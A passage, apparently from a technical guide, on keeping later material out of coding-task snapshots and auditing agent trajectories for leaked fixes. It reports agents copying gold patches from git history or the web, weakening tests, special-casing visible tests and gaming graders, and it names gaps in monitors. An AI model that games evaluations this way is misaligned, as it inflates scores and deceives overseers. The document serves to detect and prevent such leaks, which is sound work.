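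A commit has one date for when its author wrote the change and another for when someone last recorded it. The second date changes if a developer replays the commit onto newer code, so ancestry is more reliable than dates. A commit is an ancestor of the base commit if git can reach it by going back through the history from there. Any text in an ancestor of the correct base commit is older than the cut-off.

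Paina and colleagues point out that a commit outside the snapshot's ancestry only suggests later origin, because a developer may have written it earlier and merged it late. For example, a tabread developer might write a note about file encodings on a side branch on 20 February and merge it on 12 March. The commit is then not an ancestor of the base commit of 3 March, even though it is older. The note isn't later material, but if it turns up in the snapshot, the file comparison rightly reports it because it wasn't in the main code on 3 March.

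Some Python projects work out their version number from git tags, which are labels on particular commits. If a task maker deletes the tags to hide later history, the build may fail or produce a meaningless version. Paina and colleagues therefore look up the correct version in the original repository and supply it during the build.

### How many warnings are right

Even a good check produces mostly false warnings if leaks are rare. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 snapshots leak the fix, and a check flags 90% of these and 10% of the others. It therefore flags 27 snapshots that leak the fix and 97 that don't.

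| | Leaking snapshots | Clean snapshots | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 30 | 970 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 27 | 97 | 27 of 124, or 22% |
| Still flagged after a second check | 21.6 | 4.85 | 21.6 of 26.45, or 82% |

The second check looks only at the 124 flagged snapshots. It keeps 80% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. In general, if a share *p* of the snapshots leak, and a check flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

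*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.03, the false flags outnumber the true ones because there are so many more clean snapshots than leaked ones. If 300 of the 1,000 snapshots leaked, 79% of the flags from the first check alone would be correct. The number of flags is also a poor guide to the number of leaks, since a set with no leaks would still produce about 100 flags, compared with 124 here.

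Adding the second check raises the share of flagged snapshots that contain leaks from 22% to 82%, but it also raises the number of missed leaks from 3 to 8.4 out of 30. That trade-off may be acceptable to a task maker who has to review every flag by hand. Someone with more tasks than they need could skip the second check and discard all 124 flagged snapshots, losing 97 clean ones.

Researchers have used the same two-step design for other problems, and their results suggest that the invented figures are realistic. In Kim and colleagues' search for cheating in trajectories, a language model upheld 31 of 546 flags, or 5.7%. Paina and colleagues looked for pairs of reports that describe the same bug. In their validation, a broad filter reduced 17,177 pairs to 469 and kept all 67 true matches, which made up about 14% of the remaining pairs. A language model then judged those pairs with about 99%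 precision and missed one or two matches per run.

Leaks are probably harder to judge than matching bug reports, since the reviewer has to decide whether a passage bears on the fix. PROBE also shows how unreliable such judgments can be. An agent and a person separately reviewed the same 100 bugs in the benchmark. The agent rejected 17 and the person 12, with only 6 in common. If the person was right every time, only about a third of the agent's rejections were correct, and it missed half of the bad entries. Paina and colleagues concluded that the two agreed barely more than chance would predict, and kept all the bugs.

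*SWE-Time* had better results with a more detailed rubric. Two senior engineers separately reviewed 200 candidate tasks for leaks, unclear requests and ambiguous answers, and agreed on 91% of them. For another set of the benchmark's tasks, a language model proposed decisions and had to support them with quotations, which the researchers checked against the original text. People then reviewed 657 of these tasks and removed 26 more, though not necessarily because of leaks. Requiring quotations would work well for a leak check, because a reviewer could look up the passage behind each flag in the base commit.

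The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same name search, the same ordinary words are likely to cause false flags in both. If the second check keeps half of the false flags instead of 5%, 48.5 clean snapshots remain flagged alongside the 21.6 leaking ones, and only 31% of the flags are right. A reviewer helps more by looking up the commit that added each flagged line than by rereading the line.

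All of this requires a rough estimate of how many of the leaks the first check finds. One way to get it is to plant known leaks in clean snapshots, such as a changelog line in one and a newer installed copy in another, and count how many the check reports. This takes less work than reviewing unflagged snapshots, because only 3 of the 876 in the example leak, and a sample of 100 would probably contain none.

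## Finding out whether agents used later material

A file check can show that a task image contains later material, but not whether agents find or use it. Before a release, task makers can test this by asking an agent to look for leaks. After real runs, auditors can search the trajectories for signs that an agent read the fix.

### Adversarial rollouts

In an adversarial rollout, an agent tries to recover the solution from its surroundings instead of working it out. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, used such trials to screen tasks for training Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5. As in *FeatureBench*, each task asks an agent to rebuild a deleted feature. The screening works like this:

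1. The agent searches everything that a normal agent could see in the container, including compiled files, caches, installed copies of the project, and files left behind by the agents that built the task.
2. It records the commands and outputs behind each suspected leak.
3. A separate review compares this evidence with the reference solution and the hidden tests.
4. If the review confirms that an agent could use the material to skip the intended work, the task is out.

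The review keeps good tasks from being wrongly flagged when an agent is too eager to find leaks. For example, an agent looking for leaks in tabread might report a cached copy of release 2.3, and a reviewer with the gold patch could see that this copy doesn't contain `keep_empty`.

The list of places to search suits tasks that start by deleting code. For a repair task, the instructions should also have the agent search changelogs, documentation, deprecation notices and package records. The reviewer should then check whether this material reveals a name that the hidden tests need, as the changelog line about `keep_empty` does.

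A trial that finds no leak is fairly weak evidence that none exists. If one trial finds a given leak with probability *q*, the chance that *k* independent trials all miss it is (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *q* = 0.6, three trials all miss the leak 6.4% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because trials with the same model tend to cover the same places. Planting known leaks, as for the file check, and counting how often a trial finds them gives a rough estimate of *q*.

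Agents find problems that people overlook. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited their 147 training environments throughout the run described in *Avalon-M1*, a report on training a model to work in teams of agents. They merged fixes into 114 environment repositories, and many types of problem first appeared in the agents' behaviour, not in code review.

Ye and colleagues also run every task in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two with the starting code and pass in the four with the reference solution. This is a good way to catch unstable tests. A correct solution that passes only 80% of the time would pass all four runs with probability 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.41. Like simpler validation, this check can't catch leaks.

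Another of their filters keeps only tasks that a strong model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. This removes tasks with a leak so obvious that every attempt succeeds. But if the model finds the leak in only some attempts, the task appears to have the ideal difficulty.

Ye and colleagues compared training on their 5,545 finished tasks, which had been screened for leaks, with training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on the finished tasks scored 0.59 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, 4.59 higher on the repair benchmark DeepSWE, and 4.49 higher on validation tasks from their own pipeline. However, the unfiltered set also lacked the container cleaning, the six-container check, the success-rate filter, and a review that removed tasks with faulty tests. The results therefore support using all these steps together, but we can't tell from them how much the leak screening contributed.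 Measuring that would require training on two sets that differ only in the leak screening.

### Auditing trajectories in two stages

Trajectory audits usually work like the file check, with simple rules first and then review by a language model or a person.

Kim and colleagues used this method on FrogNano's attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Their rules searched the agent's commands and outputs, code and test changes, and claims of success, and flagged 546 of 2,499 trajectories. A language model then reviewed the gold patch, the agent's patch and the suspicious steps, and upheld 31 of the flags. Ordinary uses of git, downloads of data that an issue linked to, and new regression tests caused many of the false alarms. The model's prompt therefore includes a warning that most flags are wrong and an instruction to abstain when the evidence is unclear.

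Much of the judging consists of telling old commits from later ones. The instructions rank the evidence, starting with the most reliable:

1. The commit's date, compared with the date of the base commit.
2. The form of the command. Asking git for a file as it stood before a certain commit normally recovers old code.
3. Whether the commit appears in git's ordinary log, which lists only ancestors of the current state.
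4. Issue numbers, if they clearly belong to the same series.

A commit counts as a leak from the future if it cites the task's issue, touches the same files as the gold patch and is later than the base commit. These rules are for git history, but an auditor can also apply them to a line in a file by looking up the commit that added it.

The report's other figures are harder to use, because they don't agree with each other:

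| Figure in the report | Equivalent number of runs out of 2,499 |
|---|---|
| 31 flags upheld | 31 (1.24%) |
| 2.5% of trajectories confirmed as attempts to cheat | About 62 |
| Attempts to cheat in 3.07% of cases | About 77 |

Kim and colleagues don't reconcile these figures. The figures may come from different sets of runs or different judges, since one passage describes a majority vote among three models and another a single judge. The three models agreed on 93% of their verdicts. Probably between 1% and 3% of the runs contained an attempt, though most of these were attempts to weaken tests or search for later commits.

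Kim and colleagues also report that no attempt led to a solved task, because the evaluation software and infrastructure blocked them all. Yet they call their worked example, a run on a Django task, a confirmed, effective case. At step 27 of 64, the agent requested the files changed by the pull request that fixed the bug from GitHub. The response contained the gold patch. The agent submitted a patch that added the same condition and received a reward of 1.

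The evaluation software restores the hidden test files before grading, which undoes any weakening of the tests but doesn't stop an agent from copying a fix. The example comes from a saved version of the model in the fifth round of training, so it may not be among the runs for which no successes were reported. "Effective" in this rubric also means only that the behaviour could plausibly have changed the reward. Still, the example shows that the evaluation setup didn't prevent the agent from copying the fix, and the claim of no successes needs a correction or at least an explanation.

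### Later text that an audit would clear

FrogNano's judge treats any text already in the project's files as fair to read, on the assumption that the snapshot equals the base commit. This is reasonable if the snapshot is correct, but if it is wrong, the audit misses leaks in those files.

The tabread snapshot from between the two commits has a changelog that already mentions `keep_empty`. An agent could search the project for "empty", see the changelog line, add the parameter and pass the hidden test. It wouldn't have used git history or the network, or changed a test, so the rules would probably not flag the run. If they flagged it for some other reason, the judge would find the line in the starting files and clear the agent. The agent would have done nothing wrong, since reading a changelog is ordinary work, but the score would still be inflated and the audit would report no problem with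 the task.

The judge could also miss fixes that agents read in installed copies. Its instructions describe a leaked gold patch as one that the agent took from git history or the network, which doesn't cover an agent that read the fix in a `.tox` folder, as in the Mako task.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition in *AuraForge*. They audited 5,174 runs, covering 26 combinations of model and agent software, on SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents write features whose original versions had security flaws. Agents had access to git history and the network, but the prompt prohibited them from retrieving the reference code. The audit rules flagged any read in a folder of installed or bundled packages, along with reads of other commits, downloads from code hosts and installations of a specific package version. A language model then decided whether the agent had obtained the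 reference code, cited the relevant steps, and recorded how the code first entered the trajectory.

The rules flagged about a quarter of the runs, and the model found retrieval in 16% of all runs. Roughly two in three flags were therefore correct, compared with one in eighteen for FrogNano, partly because retrieval was more common in these runs. The retrieval rate reached 40% for one model.

Most of the retrieved code came from git history, but some came from packages in the container. In some runs, the agent found a copy of the project in the Python environment of its own scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands. Installing a scaffold can also install recent versions of popular libraries that it depends on. A file check of the task image would miss such a copy if the scaffold is installed later, and an adversarial rollout would find the copy only if the rollout uses the same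 scaffold as the real runs.

Wang and colleagues still don't count reading the project's current files, so their audit would also clear the agent that read the tabread changelog.

The same gap appears in a list of behaviours from the Alibaba team that trains the Qwen models. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) sorts suspicious behaviour in training runs into seven types and gives the evidence that an auditor can see for each. Across all runs, the model passed the tests 59.99% of the time.

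| Behaviour | Evidence in the trajectory | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a solution | Downloads a patch or applies a copied one, including a local gold patch | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | Searches for the exact issue title, the pull request or package archives | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Mining the project's history | Searches git's log, tags or stored objects | 21.11% | 56.55% |
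| Fitting the code to visible tests | Adds special cases for test names or sample inputs | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Patching for the grader | Bases a change on how the grader is likely to work | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Changing the test setup | Edits test configuration, time limits or dependency versions | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Changing the expected results | Weakens assertions or marks tests to be skipped | 3.69% | 47.29% |

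The team had already removed later commits from the git history and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. This may be why the runs that mined the history did slightly worse than average. The high pass rate for retrieved solutions suggests that retrieval helps, but agents may retrieve solutions more often on certain kinds of task, so the difference in pass rates doesn't measure how much retrieval helps.

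None of the seven types covers a changelog, a documentation page or a comment in the snapshot, which affects the team's main result. They trained a model with a monitor that lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour, and updated the monitor as new tricks appeared. On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of runs that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures come from the same monitor used in training, so a run that succeeded by reading later text in the snapshot would count as clean unless the monitor had a pattern for it.

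Auditors can check whether agents saw later material by combining the file check with the trajectories. The file check lists later lines and later copies, and a script can flag every trajectory that contains one of those lines. The script should search the outputs as well as the commands, since an agent that searches the whole project for "empty" can see the changelog line without naming the changelog.

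Old trajectories are worth keeping for this purpose. CAISI points out that SWE-bench publishes the logs and trajectories of its leaderboard entries. After people discovered that agents could find fixes in git history, outsiders could measure how much this had affected the results. Someone who discovers a later changelog in a widely used task could do the same.

### Reading or remembering

An agent that writes `keep_empty` may have read the name in the snapshot, remembered it from training or guessed it. Its use of the name points to a fault in the snapshot only if it read the name there.

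GPT-5.2 seems to have used Django's `edit_only` parameter from memory. The task was one of 31 that the model solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". If it had just read the release notes, it would have seen a single version number, so the vagueness suggests recall. Searching the task image would provide better evidence, because the model can't have read about `edit_only` there if the name doesn't appear in the image.

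When the image does contain the name, the order of events is the most useful evidence. If `keep_empty` first appears in search output at step 12 and the agent adds the parameter at step 15, the agent probably read the name there. If the agent mentions the name in its reasoning at step 3, before any output has shown it, the agent more likely remembered or guessed it, even if it opens the changelog later. An agent can also remember a name without writing it down and then use a file to confirm it. The Mako agent claimed to have done something similar, though the auditor found no earlier draft.

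In FrogNano's Django example, Kim and colleagues print only the suspicious steps. These show that the agent fetched the gold patch at step 27, but not whether it had already written the fix. An audit that reports copying should therefore give both the step at which the agent saw the source and the step at which it first wrote the decisive line.

Copied comments show that an agent's patch comes from the developers' version, but not how the agent got that version. To test this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified tasks for up to 15 turns, without giving them the project's files. Claude Opus 4.5 still quoted a comment from Astropy word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new username pattern from Django given only the task's identifier.

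An agent can also copy a fix without copying the comments. The gold patch that FrogNano's agent saw added a condition and reworded the comment below it. The agent's submitted patch contains the condition but keeps the old comment, so an auditor who looked only for copied comments would have missed this case.

Overall similarity to the gold patch has the same weakness. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and test writing, compares successful patches with the reference solutions and finds them too different to be word-for-word recall, but adds that this doesn't rule out contamination. According to the same paper, Anthropic screened several versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation before reporting scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Such screening can find long copied passages, but it is unlikely to find a single copied parameter name, and it can't show whether a long passage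 came from a file or from training.

Testing a model's memory before giving it any files provides a useful baseline. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), each model received a task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue text, and human experts decided whether to reveal more or ask for details. For every model, more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks produced clear evidence of recall. In more than 18%, the model recalled part of the patch or the tests. When an agent uses information it shouldn't have about one of these tasks, memory is a serious alternative explanation to later material in the repository.

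The baseline can overestimate or underestimate what a model will recall during a normal run. Persistent questioning may lead a model to recall a fix that it would not have thought of otherwise. A model may also fail the memory test but remember the fix when something in the project prompts it, as the version number seems to have done for `edit_only`.

The most direct test is to remove the file and run the task again. One rerun shows little, because agents behave differently from run to run. In an invented example, 14 of 20 agents add a parameter called `keep_empty` when the changelog line is present, and 5 of 20 do so when it is gone. Those 5 must have remembered the name, guessed it, or found it somewhere else. The difference of 9 estimates the changelog line's effect. Counting uses of the name is more informative than counting passes, since an agent can know the name and still write faulty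 code.

The setup program for *PBT-Bench* (2026), a software testing benchmark, applied patches to the project's files and sometimes left backup copies of the originals, with names ending in `.orig`. The researchers searched the transcripts for five ways of reading such a file and found matches in 383 of 4,800 runs (8%). They then deleted the backups and repeated all three runs of a problem if any of them had read a backup, for a total of 672 repeated runs.

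Reading the backups had no detectable effect on the benchmark's recall score. The test compared runs on the same problem in 160 groups where some runs had read a backup and others hadn't (*p* = 0.31). This doesn't prove the effect was zero, and the result may not carry over to repair tasks, where a copy of the fix can be the whole answer. It does show that counting the agents that opened a file is a poor substitute for measuring the file's effect on scores.

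### Scores with the web and git history closed

A Cursor study of Claude Opus 4.8 also found many runs that retrieved the fix, but a much smaller effect on scores. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that a model audited 731 of Opus's SWE-bench Pro trajectories without knowing which had passed. In 57% of them, Opus found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from git history. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

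Cursor then ran the benchmark again under stricter conditions. It replaced the git history with a single commit and blocked the network, except for a list of package registries. These are the results for three models, at their highest settings where there was a choice:

| Model | Drop on SWE-bench Pro, in points | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 | 0.3 |
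| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1 (from 87.1% to 73.0%) | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 (from 74.7% to 54.0%) | 7.5 |

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes involved retrieval, successes with retrieval made up about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points under the stricter conditions. Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieval, either by its own work or from memory. It may also have found some answers through a route that the stricter conditions left open.

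Cursor's changes don't stop agents from reading any later material in the task image, such as a later changelog in the snapshot or a newer copy of the project among the installed packages. Those files were available in both sets of runs, so the drops measure the effect of access to git history and the web, not the effect of later files. The package registries were also open, so an agent may still have been able to download a newer release of the project and read it, as o3 did in CAISI's tests.

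The study contains one clear case of a later file affecting an agent. In a task made from a 2019 bug in jq, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the system. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the fix.

On the five-level scale, the installed jq revealed only that a fix existed, but this changed what the agent did next. If such an agent then finds the patch online, an auditor who records only the source of the copied code will attribute the run to the web. Counts by source may therefore understate the influence of later files. Package metadata with a future version number, like that in the source images of Cuadron and Gupta, can also hint that a fix exists.

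Cursor sells a coding agent, and Jain uses the results to argue for benchmarks made from private code, such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says its standard score there isn't reliable. The size of the drops also depends on the prompt. Agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by 6.87 points when the researchers removed only the later git history. Cursor found a drop of under 1 point for the same model after closing both the history and the web. Differences in prompts and agent software may explain this, since the paper also reports that leaked history raised scores by 17 and 21 points for two Qwen models that the researchers had told to inspect it. The researchers kept the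 project's files identical in both sets of containers, so their figures don't measure the effect of later files either.

Agents can also switch to another route when one is closed. After Zarov and colleagues removed later commits from a set of repair tasks called OpenSWE, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the repository or the pull request from GitHub. Those 24 sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and received about 87% of the total reward. In another set of tasks, SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 full rewards went to sessions with such downloads.

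Zarov and colleagues found these cases by auditing between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They searched the tool calls and outputs for suspicious patterns, looked for clusters of identical scores, and reconstructed what the agents actually did in the three best sessions in each environment. They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything. Looking at the best sessions is a sensible way to find unknown leaks because the auditor doesn't have to guess in advance how the information leaked.

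They didn't test what agents do when later files are the only way left to find the fix. But the shift from git history to the web suggests that agents in a closed container would turn to installed copies and other files more often than agents that can download the patch. The low counts from open environments, such as 6 of the 182 cases in the Endor Labs audit and 2 of 498 tasks for o3 in CAISI's review, may understate how often agents would use later files if the easier routes were closed.

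## Building and repairing snapshots so that nothing later remains

A task maker who finds later material can rebuild the snapshot from the right base commit, redact the text, or drop the task. It usually makes sense to try these options in that order because rebuilding, unlike redaction, also removes leaks that the checks missed.

### Rebuild, redact or drop

The task maker rebuilds a snapshot by restoring the correct base commit in a fresh copy of the repository and building a new task image from it. If the fix took several commits, the correct base is the state before the first one, and the gold patch has to include them all. For the version of #418 that was split in two, the new gold patch would add the changelog line and the documentation note along with the code.

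The main difficulty is getting old code to run. For *VulnBump*, a benchmark on upgrading vulnerable packages, Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues (2026) tried 767 candidate projects, many at older commits, in standard images with Java 17, Node 20 or Python 3.11. Dependencies installed in 508, and tests ran in only 199. Age was only one cause of these failures, since many projects had no usable tests or needed a separate database.

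Redaction suits snapshots with no matching commit, such as those made by deleting a feature or editing a release archive. It can also help when the base commit is correct but contains text about a fix that already existed on another branch, like the 15 March tutorial in the tabread example.

Dropping the task is best when the answer is spread over so much text that no one can be sure of removing it all. This does little harm to a large training set, but it can skew a benchmark. Projects that document their changes thoroughly are probably more likely to leave a trace of the fix, so dropping every flagged task would leave poorly documented projects overrepresented.

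### Installing packages as of the cut-off date

Rebuilding the project's files doesn't change the packages it depends on, so the task maker also has to stop the installer from choosing newer ones. Python's two main installers, pip and uv, can now do this. pip gained the option in version 26.0, according to *whats new in pip 26.0* (2026), by the pip developer ichard26. uv already had one, which its developer, Astral, describes in the documentation.

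| | pip | uv |
|---|---|---|
| Option | `--uploaded-prior-to` | `--exclude-newer` |
| Effect of the date 2025-03-03 | Allows files uploaded before 3 March | Also allows files uploaded on 3 March |
| Package index without upload times | The option doesn't work | uv treats the files as unavailable, unless the user exempts the package or index |

A full timestamp with a time zone avoids the difference in the second row. If the tabread base commit dates from 10:00 on 3 March, a bare date would make uv allow a package uploaded that evening and make pip exclude one uploaded earlier that morning.

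The third row matters for private indexes and mirrors, which may omit upload times. PyPI provides one for every file, but *PEP 700*, the Python standard that defines the field, makes it optional.

Willison, in *uv pip install --exclude-newer example*, highlights a command from the tests of typing_extensions, a Python package. It reads the date of the latest commit from git and passes it to uv as the cut-off. However, it wrongly adds a "Z", which stands for UTC, to a time that git prints in the committer's own time zone, so the cut-off would be nine hours too late for a developer in Tokyo. The command also has to run before anyone replaces the project's history with a single new commit, because that commit would have the date of the build.

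These options have gaps of their own:

- uv applies its limit only to packages from an index, so a dependency that comes straight from a git repository can still be newer.
- uv's pip-style commands don't downgrade packages that are already installed unless the user adds `--reinstall`. A copy of tabread 2.6.0 in the base image would therefore stay there.
- uv compares the upload time of each file, not the release date of the version. If a project released a version in January and uploaded a ready-built file for another system in April, a March cut-off excludes that file, and uv may have to build the package from source.

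The installer can also reveal the fix. A task made from the requests repository shouldn't contain a 2026 version of pip, because pip bundles a recent copy of requests. The task maker can run the new installer in a separate build container and copy only the resulting packages into the task image.

Another solution is to filter the index itself. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a benchmark on adapting projects to newer dependencies, uses pypi-timemachine, a tool that sits between the installer and PyPI and passes on only the package records from before a chosen date. Each project gets two environments, one with the packages available at the date of its commit and one with those available at a later date. The installer needs no special option, so this should also work with versions of pip that predate `--uploaded-prior-to`. The full benchmark contains 1,145 projects, which suggests that the method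 works at scale.

Building tasks soon after the fix leaves less later material to exclude. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, which can be extended automatically. Its small version uses issues from October 2024 to March 2025, and the paper appeared in May 2025, so packages had only a few months to change. However, a project's next release can still come out in that time.

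System packages need a separate limit. Debian keeps dated copies of its package archive, and a task maker can point the system's package manager to the copy from 3 March 2025. The package manager normally rejects old package lists as expired, so the task maker has to turn off that check. The base image also needs a fixed identifier, because maintainers move a name such as `python:3.11` to a newer image with each update.

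### When old packages cause trouble

An environment rebuilt from the past also has that period's security holes. This is usually acceptable in an isolated container, and it is realistic. Pasiunaite and colleagues report data from Snyk, a company that sells security scanners, in which 89% of the vulnerabilities found in customers' dependencies were still open.

Upgrading every vulnerable package can break the project. As a baseline, Pasiunaite and colleagues installed the version that Snyk recommended and changed nothing else. The project installed, built and passed its tests after only 64.2% of the 307 upgrades. A scanner can also recommend a release that contains the fix. For example, this could happen if the task concerns a vulnerability in tabread and the image contains an older installed copy of tabread. If a company's rules require some upgrades, the task maker should allow them one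 package at a time and search each new version for the names in *L*, the list of names that only the fix introduces.

A project can mark a release on PyPI as withdrawn, or "yanked", and installers then normally skip it. If a project yanks a release after March 2025, an installation with a March 2025 cut-off can therefore differ from what a developer got at the time. Requesting the exact version usually still installs the yanked release. If the project deleted the release, the task maker needs a saved copy or a neighbouring version from before the cut-off. One of the failures in VulnBump came from a package that was no longer on PyPI. If a release was withdrawn because it contained malware, it's better to use another version and record the difference.

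Some projects need a newer tool to build, for example because an old release of Setuptools may not run on the only Python version in the base image. uv lets the user exempt a single package from the cut-off or give it a separate date. pip's `--build-constraint` option limits the versions of build tools without affecting the packages installed in the environment. Either way, the build should run in a separate container, so that the newer tool and its bundled libraries stay out of the task image.

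Newer tools can also reject old files. Since version 0.12, uv has accepted only `.tar.gz` and `.zip` source archives. If a dependency from 2012 exists only as a `.tar.bz2` file, the task maker has to use another installer or repack the archive.

### Version numbers computed from git tags

Some projects take their version number from git tags. During the build, a tool such as setuptools-scm computes the version from the latest tag before the current commit and the number of commits since that tag. If tabread did this and had 40 commits after its last tag, 2.3.0, its version would by default be 2.3.1.dev40, followed by a short commit identifier.

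If the task maker deletes the `.git` folder, the build normally stops with an error. If the repository instead has a single new commit and no tags, setuptools-scm falls back to a version such as 0.1.dev1. A version this low can bring the fix back into the image, because even a test tool that requires only tabread 2.0 would cause the same problem as tablecheck.

The task maker can supply the version number by hand, but it is easy to pick the wrong one. Someone who looks up the project on PyPI, or reads in the issue that the bug was "fixed in 2.4.0", may enter 2.4.0. The build then works, and the package satisfies a tool that requires 2.4.0. But the number gives the agent a hint that the fix exists, and it can change how other code behaves. A package might check for version 2.4.0 and then call `read` with `keep_empty=True`, which fails because the snapshot doesn't have that parameter yet. Cuadron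 and Gupta found wrong version numbers in the metadata of their finished images, though they don't say whether this kind of mistake was the cause.

As in *PROBE*, the correct number comes from the original repository:

1. Check out the base commit in a full copy of the repository, with its tags.
2. Run the project's version tool there and write down the result.
3. Remove the later history.
4. Give the recorded number to the build. For setuptools-scm, this takes an environment variable.
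5. Check that the installed metadata shows the same number.

Git looks only at tags on ancestors of the current commit, so tags from later releases on the same branch don't affect the result.

The task maker can also keep the old history. *SWE-Time* builds a separate repository for each task, with a history that ends at the cut-off and commits that keep their original identifiers. If the old tags stay too, the version tool works without a workaround, and the agent can trace a regression through earlier commits as a developer would. This takes more care than making a single commit, because git can keep later commits in storage even when no branch or tag leads to them.

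### What redaction can break

Deleting a whole changelog or README can break the build if the package description draws on that file, as in the Setuptools example. Restoring the file from the base commit avoids this. If no such version exists, the task maker can delete only the later entries.

Deleting text can also break the gold patch. Pull request #418 adds a line to the changelog, and git locates the spot by matching the surrounding lines. If someone has removed those lines, the patch won't apply, even though the code change is fine. The task maker can leave the changelog out of the gold patch, provided the hidden tests don't need it.

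Some projects run the examples in their documentation as tests. Removing an example that uses `keep_empty` may leave a later example without the data it relies on, or remove a test that the grader checks for. VulnBump's grader counts a missing test as a failure. The task maker therefore has to rerun the full test suite after redacting and update the list of expected tests.

A visible gap can be a clue. From "New in 2.4: the [removed] parameter", an agent can learn that the fix adds a parameter, and probably to which function. Removing the whole note is better. The task maker should do this before creating the commit that the agent will see, because otherwise the agent can run `git diff` and read exactly what was removed.

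Removing only the names may not be enough. In *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models had to predict which files a pull request would change. A filter first removed file names, paths and newly introduced names from the prompts, which came in four levels of detail. The researchers scored the predictions from 0 to 1, counting both missed files and wrong ones. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 without extra tools:

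| Project | Least detailed prompt | Most detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DragonFly, a database | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| React, a library for user interfaces | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The more detailed prompts helped even without the names. Similarly, a changelog entry with `keep_empty` blanked out could still point an agent to the right part of the code.

Redacting too much makes a task less realistic. A developer fixing tabread in March 2025 could have read its documentation and the changelog up to 2.3, and might have learned from them how the project names its parameters. An agent should be able to do the same. If the hidden tests depend on a name that nobody could infer from the documentation or changelog, the task maker can put it in the task description, as *FeatureBench* does.

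### Four published designs

Sun and colleagues use one snapshot per project for many tasks. They choose a cut-off date, take the last commit before it, and collect 50 pull requests that developers merged afterwards. For DragonFly, the cut-off is 1 January 2026 and the commit dates from 30 December 2025. Three conditions guard against leaks:

- The files and any index built from them come only from the chosen commit, and the later git history is inaccessible.
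- Developers merged every pull request after the cut-off.
- The filter has removed revealing names from every prompt.

This keeps a later changelog out of the files, because the snapshot is older than every task. But the second condition doesn't catch a fix split over two pull requests if developers merged the first before the cut-off. The design would also need changes for repair tasks. A pull request from months after the cut-off may depend on code missing from the snapshot, so its gold patch may not apply. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem because their models only name files. Sun and colleagues don't run a build or any tests, so their results don't cover installed copies.

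VulnBump gives the agent a copy of one commit without history, tags or a link to the original repository. It also blocks GitHub and several mirrors, except for two projects that need GitHub during setup. Package registries stay open because the agent's job is to install newer packages. But about 25 of the 43 repositories are published libraries, so an agent can download a later release of the project it is working on. Pasiunaite and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't keep the Claude Code transcripts, so nobody can check whether it happened in those runs. In a repair task, this setup would allow an agent to do what o3 did in CAISI's tests.

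*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes a stricter setup that copies the repository, checks out the commit with the bug, and replaces the history with a single commit. The agent's container can reach the language model but not the public internet. This should keep out later text if the recorded commit is right, but it doesn't remove newer software already in the image. The dataset includes bugs in jq, Vim and libxml2, which Linux distributions also ship as system packages, so an image could contain a newer compiled copy. The paper recommends clearing build caches, which would help with leftover build products but not with system packages.

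*Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also starts from the base commit. Before each run, the pipeline deletes the git objects that contain the fix or the hidden tests. It restores them after the agent finishes because the grader needs some of them. During the run, all outside connections lead to a closed port. But compatible tasks from the same group of releases share an environment configuration, which the team may adapt from a neighbouring version. The environment could therefore contain later packages, as could the shared environments in *MEnvAgent*. The team audits trajectories for content from the reference solution, which might catch an agent that copied from such a package.

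| Design | Later text in the project's files | Later copy already in the image | Later copy from a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Kept out, except after a split fix | Not tested, since the models only name files | Not tested |
| VulnBump | Kept out if the commit is right | Can remain | Available |
| *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* | Kept out if the commit is right | Can remain | Blocked |
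| *Sage-A1.5* | Kept out if the base commit is right | Can remain | Blocked |

None of the four papers describes a date limit on packages. Adding one to the setup in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* or *Sage-A1.5*, along with a search for installed copies like the one that led to *Maco-RL*'s removals, would prevent much of the remaining leakage.

### Repairing the tabread snapshot

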